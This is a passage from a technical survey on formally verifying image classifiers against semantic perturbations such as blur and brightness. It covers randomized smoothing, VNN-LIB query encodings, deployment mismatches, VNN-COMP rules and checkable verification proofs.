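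The main advance is generality. Gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power, can now be combined with contrast without a new proof. There is less evidence that the certificates are stronger. For shifts with Gaussian parameters, the new bound reduces to the TSS radius, so the gap of 21 points must come from the networks, the sampling or the implementation. Li and colleagues had already certified 50.0% of images for shifts of up to 100 pixels, which covers the whole ±56 range because its farthest corner is 79 pixels away. They had also certified 32.8% for blur, shift, brightness and contrast together, with shifts of up to 10 pixels and brightness and contrast changes of 20%.

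The 9% for contrast with shifts has a different cause. Korzh and colleagues found that wide random changes of both kinds often left the correct class with less than half the votes, which makes a certificate impossible. Their method excludes rotation and scaling. Its 0.1% error rate applies only to the votes and doesn't cover errors in the numerical estimates $\xi$ and $\hat g$, though these changed little in their tests when they used more samples.

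### Noise shaped by similar images

The newest approach, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026), needs no list of transformations. It finds an image's 500 nearest neighbours in a dataset, measures the directions in which they vary, and adds more noise along the directions in which they vary most. Rescaling these directions turns the noise back into an ordinary Gaussian, so the usual radius applies after rescaling and corresponds to an ellipsoid around the original image.

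Niazi and colleagues certified predictions of whether the person was smiling in 100 CelebA portraits. At a noise level of 0.5, certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 45% for the older method, which adds equal noise to every pixel. The same level does not mean the same amount of noise in the two methods, but they report that tests with matched amounts also favoured the neighbours' directions. They did not retrain the networks for noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that voting classifiers tend to perform poorly without such training, so the comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage.

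The certificate also applies only if the noise stays fixed when the image changes. A deployed system would normally look up the changed image's own neighbours and use different noise, so the proof does not cover the resulting vote. Users also cannot tell in advance whether the ellipsoid includes a particular rotation or blur. For radar images, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) instead takes the vote over synthesised views of the scene. It reports better accuracy under attack than with pixel noise, but with more computation.

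### Comparison with deterministic proofs

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that smoothing works with large networks of any architecture because it needs only their predictions. For resolvable transformations, it also handles extra parameters well. If one parameter can change by one standard deviation, a certificate needs 84.1% of the votes. If four can each change by that much, the distance doubles and the requirement rises to 97.7%. By contrast, when a method splits parameter ranges into pieces, each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces. Combining rotation and scaling removes smoothing's advantage, because TSS would have to sample a grid of angles and sizes.

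Deterministic proofs are competitive on small images. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 10 degrees, TSS certified 70.6% of images in 53 seconds each. Yang and colleagues, using certified training, certified 63.2% in under half a second each, though on a faster GPU. TSS covers wider rotations and larger photographs than their Tiny ImageNet proofs, but it took about 39 minutes per image to certify rotations on ImageNet.

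Yang and colleagues object that smoothing can certify an image even when a transformation in the range causes a failure. The 0.1% is the chance of that happening for a given image, so 1,000 certificates might include about one false one. A correct certificate covers every parameter value in the range, so the 0.1% is not the share of transformations that may fail. In the brightness example with 100,000 votes, lowering the risk to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 0.506 to 0.502.

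A more serious limitation is that the certificate applies only to the voting classifier. The original network may still fail on a slightly brighter image, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the voting classifier. Yang and colleagues say this takes up to 10,000 runs of the network per image, whereas a deterministically verified network needs one.

Even then, the proof assumes an unlimited number of votes. If class A has 90% of the votes on the original image and $\sigma = 0.4$, the proof guarantees it only 51.3% after a brightness change of 0.5. If A's true share is that low, it would get less than half of 1,000 votes about one time in five. A deployed system therefore needs either many more votes or a rule for withholding an answer when the result is close.

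## Writing the specification down and checking the answer

A deterministic proof has no sampling error, but it covers only the specification given to the verifier. Someone has to encode the blur in files the verifier can read, and a mistake there can lead to a valid proof about the wrong images.

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained models, and the property from a file in VNN-LIB, the standard language at VNN-COMP. The VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample by setting limits on the inputs and stating the unwanted output. If no input fits the description, the property holds.

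### One blur query, three ways

Suppose a classifier with two classes correctly assigns the three-pixel image [0.2, 0.8, 0.4] to the first class. A full three-pixel blur turns the image into [0.33, 0.47, 0.4], so at strength $z$ the classifier should receive

$$[0.2 + 0.133z,\; 0.8 - 0.333z,\; 0.4].$$

Tools that read VNN-LIB 1.0 generally expect separate bounds on each input, so the blur has to go into the network file. That file contains the perturbation layer followed by the classifier, and its only input is $z$. The property then needs three conditions, where `X_0` is $z$ and `Y_0` and `Y_1` are the class scores:

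```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

Other benchmarks use the same workaround. LinearizeNN compares a controller's output with a linear function of its inputs, so its network has an added connection that copies the inputs to the output. According to Ladner and colleagues, a power-grid benchmark has sines and cosines in its network file because VNN-LIB did not support them.

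Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that a merged file is not the file that will run in deployment. Their new version of the language has a formal grammar and numeric types, and one query can refer to several networks or to values inside a network. The blur can therefore have its own small file, leaving the classifier's file unchanged:

```
(declare-network blur
  (declare-input Z real [1])
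  (declare-output B real [3]))
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= Z[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= Z[0] 1.0))
(assert (== X[0] B[0]))
(assert (== X[1] B[1]))
(assert (== X[2] B[2]))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The strength still needs a network to belong to, because the grammar has no free-standing variables.

A third version leaves out $z$ altogether. As the blur grows, the second pixel falls 2.5 times as fast as the first one rises, so the query can constrain the pixels directly:

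```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.3333))
(assert (== X[1] (- 1.3 (* 2.5 X[0]))))
(assert (== X[2] 0.4))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

This describes the same line segment, apart from rounding one third to 0.3333. But a verifier now receives several inputs linked by equations and has to detect that only one dimension needs searching. If it bounds the pixels separately, it analyzes the whole box again, including the spurious counterexamples.

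Ladner and colleagues describe version 2.0 as handling nonlinear operations, but its grammar allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A query can multiply two variables but cannot take a sine or a square root, so the power-grid benchmark would still have to compute its sines inside the network. For blurs, multiplication would allow a query in which both the image and the blur strength vary, which a single linear layer cannot represent.

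### What the tools accepted in 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of the language. Four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0, and none of those four involves a blur or another filter. Two concern aircraft collision avoidance, one cruise control, and one has a network with several kinds of input.

Ladner and colleagues report that tools could handle most of the 2.0 files and fell back on the 1.0 version for unsupported constructs. PyRAT added support for multiple inputs and networks, while SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, read only version 1.0. α,β-CROWN scored 600 points in the extended track, the maximum for six benchmarks, so no tool beat it on the four that required version 2.0.

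Putting the blur in the network file is still the safest choice for a query that has to run on many tools. The organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

### Translating a property into a network

A program can also do the merging. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) introduces a method that rewrites a general property as a set of robustness problems. The method puts a perturbation layer before the network to produce its input and adds layers after the network to test the output condition.

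DNNV's *Property Reduction*, the documentation for a framework built on this method, uses the example of DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from camera images. If the predicted probability of a collision is at most 0.1, the steering angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The translation has three steps:

1. It negates the property. A violation has a collision probability $p \le 0.1$ and an angle $a$ either above 5 or below −5.
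2. It separates the alternatives, which gives one problem for each direction of steering.
3. For each problem, it adds a few layers whose two outputs show whether a violation has occurred.

For steering above 5 degrees, the added layers could compute

$$\text{ReLU}(p - 0.1) + \text{ReLU}(5 - a)$$

as the first output and 0 as the second. With $p = 0.05$ and $a = 7$, the sum is 0, which signals a violation. With $p = 0.3$ it is 0.2, and the steering is allowed. (This simple version also counts an angle of exactly 5 as a violation.) The verifier only has to check whether the first output always exceeds the second. *DNNV* (2021) includes a proof that the original property holds exactly when all the resulting problems do, for properties built from linear inequalities with "and" and "or".

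DNNF, the first tool to use the method, searched only for counterexamples. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, it ran standard adversarial attacks on the translated networks and could handle conditions that link an output directly to an input.

Shriver's 2026 tool, Agate, reads an ONNX model and a VNN-LIB 2.0 file and combines all the subproblems into one network. It then runs an attack and a simple verifier in parallel. Agate came last at VNN-COMP 2026 with a score of zero, with 254 correct proofs and 955 results marked as incorrect. The score is poor evidence about the translation because it was largely due to a late bug that corrupted Agate's counterexamples. Shriver has since fixed the bug.

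If a translator of this kind supported several networks, it could turn the two-network blur query into the single-network version, but it could not check whether the blur file describes the right blur.

### From the photograph to the input vector

Blur occurs in the camera, before software resizes and rescales the image into the numbers that the classifier receives. Users care about objects such as photographs or speeds, but a verifier can only check properties of vectors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. If $e$ turns a photograph into a vector and $u$ turns the scores of the network $N$ into a decision, the system computes $u(N(e(\text{photograph})))$. Extending a proof about $N$ to the whole system requires a further argument.

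Resizing can greatly change what a blur's size means. If software shrinks a photograph from 320 pixels wide to 32, a nine-pixel blur in the camera covers less than one pixel of the classifier's input. A nine-pixel kernel in the perturbation layer corresponds to a smear of about 90 pixels in the photograph. Both are nine-pixel blurs, but we can conclude little about one from a proof about the other.

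Normalisation is less obvious. Many systems subtract an average brightness from each pixel and divide by a fixed number. A kernel whose weights sum to 1 gives the same result before or after this step, except at the border, where a padded zero represents black before normalisation and average grey afterwards. If the average is 0.5, a nine-pixel horizontal blur at the left edge of a white image gives a brightness of 0.56 when applied before normalisation and 0.78 when applied after.

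One remedy is to include resizing and normalisation in the network too, between the blur and the classifier. If both use fixed weights, they are linear and add no ReLUs. Cordeiro and colleagues would rather let users state the property of the photograph and have a compiler translate it. They knew of only one language, Vehicle, that attempted this. A related platform, CAISAR, connects to more verifiers but does not address the embedding gap.

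### When the layer and the deployed code disagree

Two programs can implement the same transformation differently, even when both apply it at the right stage of processing. Each row of this table compares a plausible perturbation layer with plausible deployed code.

| Difference | Example | Layer | Deployed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros beyond the edge, or a repeated edge pixel | First pixel of [0.2, 0.8, 0.4] after a full blur | 0.33 | 0.40 |
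| Kernel applied as written, or reversed | First sample of [1, 2, 3, 4] with the kernel [1, 0, 0.5] | 1 | 2 |
| Exact values, or 256 brightness levels | First pixel of [0.2, 0.8, 0.4] at $z = 0.3$ | 0.2400 | 0.2392 |
| No clipping, or clipping at 1 | White pixel among black ones, fully sharpened | 2 | 1 |
| Bilinear interpolation, or nearest pixel | The white pixel from the rotation example, at 2.5 degrees | 0.48 | 1 |

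The rounding error is at most about 0.002, so the query can cover it by letting each pixel vary by that amount, although this brings back thousands of input dimensions. The other differences are too large to cover this way and need a corrected layer.

Floating-point error affects the network as well as the transformation. Folding the perturbation layer into the classifier's first layer changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but it changes where the computer rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues list other causes, including parallel execution, software that fuses layers for speed, and libraries that choose between several convolution algorithms at run time. These errors are normally tiny and matter only when two classes have nearly equal scores, but Szász and colleagues' deceptive networks are exceptions.

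VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the assumption explicit. In the blur query, the type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as exact, even though the answer may then be wrong for the deployed version. Changing the type to `float32` makes the query about 32-bit floating-point numbers. Even that may not determine what a particular machine will compute, because ONNX does not specify the order of operations.

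### Testing the encoding

Before running the verifier, one can compare the perturbation layer with the deployed transformation. At $z = 0$, the layer should return the original input, and the combined network should give the classifier's usual scores. At $z = 1$, the layer should match the full transformation.

Checking only one end of the range can miss an error. The faulty time-warp matrix in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, for example, passes at $z = 0$ but fails at $z = 1$.

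Checking both ends is still not enough if the transformation follows a curve. For example, mixing a recording with a delayed copy matches a real delay only at the two ends. Comparing the outputs at random strengths would reveal the mismatch at once. Errors in only part of the range take more tests to find. The matrix above is wrong only for $z$ above about 0.77, so ten random strengths would miss the error about 7% of the time, and thirty would almost never miss it.

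These comparisons need the code that will actually run, because a test that copies the layer's formula can contain the same mistake. Comparing the final scores also helps, because a difference in resizing or normalisation may appear only there.

A counterexample can also be checked by running its $z$ through the real transformation and the deployed classifier. If the prediction changes, the failure is real, regardless of how the verifier found it. If it doesn't, the encoding may be wrong or the scores may be almost tied. A proof provides no such value, but one can still test the deployed system at many random strengths. A single error would show that the proof does not apply to that system.

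### The competition's rule for counterexamples

VNN-COMP faces the same problem of near ties when tools disagree. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. One tool might prove the original property while another found a failure just outside the permitted inputs.

In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to meet the input limits exactly. They ran each one through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and checked the output. If it also met the output conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct and could show that another tool's proof was wrong. If the output missed those conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample could not be used against another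 tool's proof.

For the blur query with one input, a counterexample at $z = 1.00001$ would fail. A counterexample at $z = 0.63$, where the wrong class trails by 0.00005, would earn points but would not refute anyone's result.

Exact input limits work well for a query in $z$, which only has to lie in a range, but are awkward for the version that links pixels by an equation. No two binary floating-point numbers satisfy $x_2 = 1.3 - 2.5x_1$ exactly, because 1.3 has no finite binary form, so a strict check would reject every stored image, even genuine blurs.

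### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list 94 of NeuralSAT's main-track results and one of α,β-CROWN's as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. They don't say how many of these are false proofs. The same two tools produced most of the published results on filters and time warps.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) points out that verifiers usually offer no evidence when they report that no counterexample exists. A verifier can instead record its reasoning so that a smaller, simpler program can check it.

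*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof production to the verifier Marabou. The proof checker mostly follows a tree of cases and adds up linear constraints. If numerical instability has led Marabou to a false proof, the check fails and the user receives a warning. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for Marabou's proofs, along with a formal proof that the checker is correct.

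The format in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* works with more than one verifier. It records how neuron splitting divided the problem. In the paper's small example, four cases cover everything:

- Neuron 4 is inactive.
- Neuron 4 is active and neuron 2 is inactive.
- Neurons 4, 2 and 1 are all active.
- Neurons 4 and 2 are active and neuron 1 is inactive.

The checker first confirms that the cases cover every allowed input. For each case, it then combines the network, the input limits and the unwanted output into a mixed-integer program and uses a solver to show that the program has no solution. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 in a leading verifier, but its result still depends on the solver being correct.

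On 400 provable robustness problems, NeuralSAT with this checker finished 363, each within 1,000 seconds, including the time to find the proof. Marabou with its own checker finished 70. The largest network had 3,920 neurons, about a tenth as many as the speech networks in VeriS's filter experiments.

The proofs can be large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), recording them takes a lot of memory and can force a verifier to switch off some of its optimisations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that shortens proofs by 37% to 82% on average.

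Structured perturbations add another obstacle, because filter queries work best with input splitting, while the checker requires every case to be a combination of neuron states. The format's grammar already allows comparisons between an input and a constant, so a case such as $z < 0.5$ would be easy to write. The checker would then have to confirm that the intervals cover the whole range of $z$, which is simple with one parameter. It would also need a manageable program for each interval, which could be harder because many neurons may still be unstable there. VNN-COMP's organisers hope to eventually require checkable proofs from every tool.
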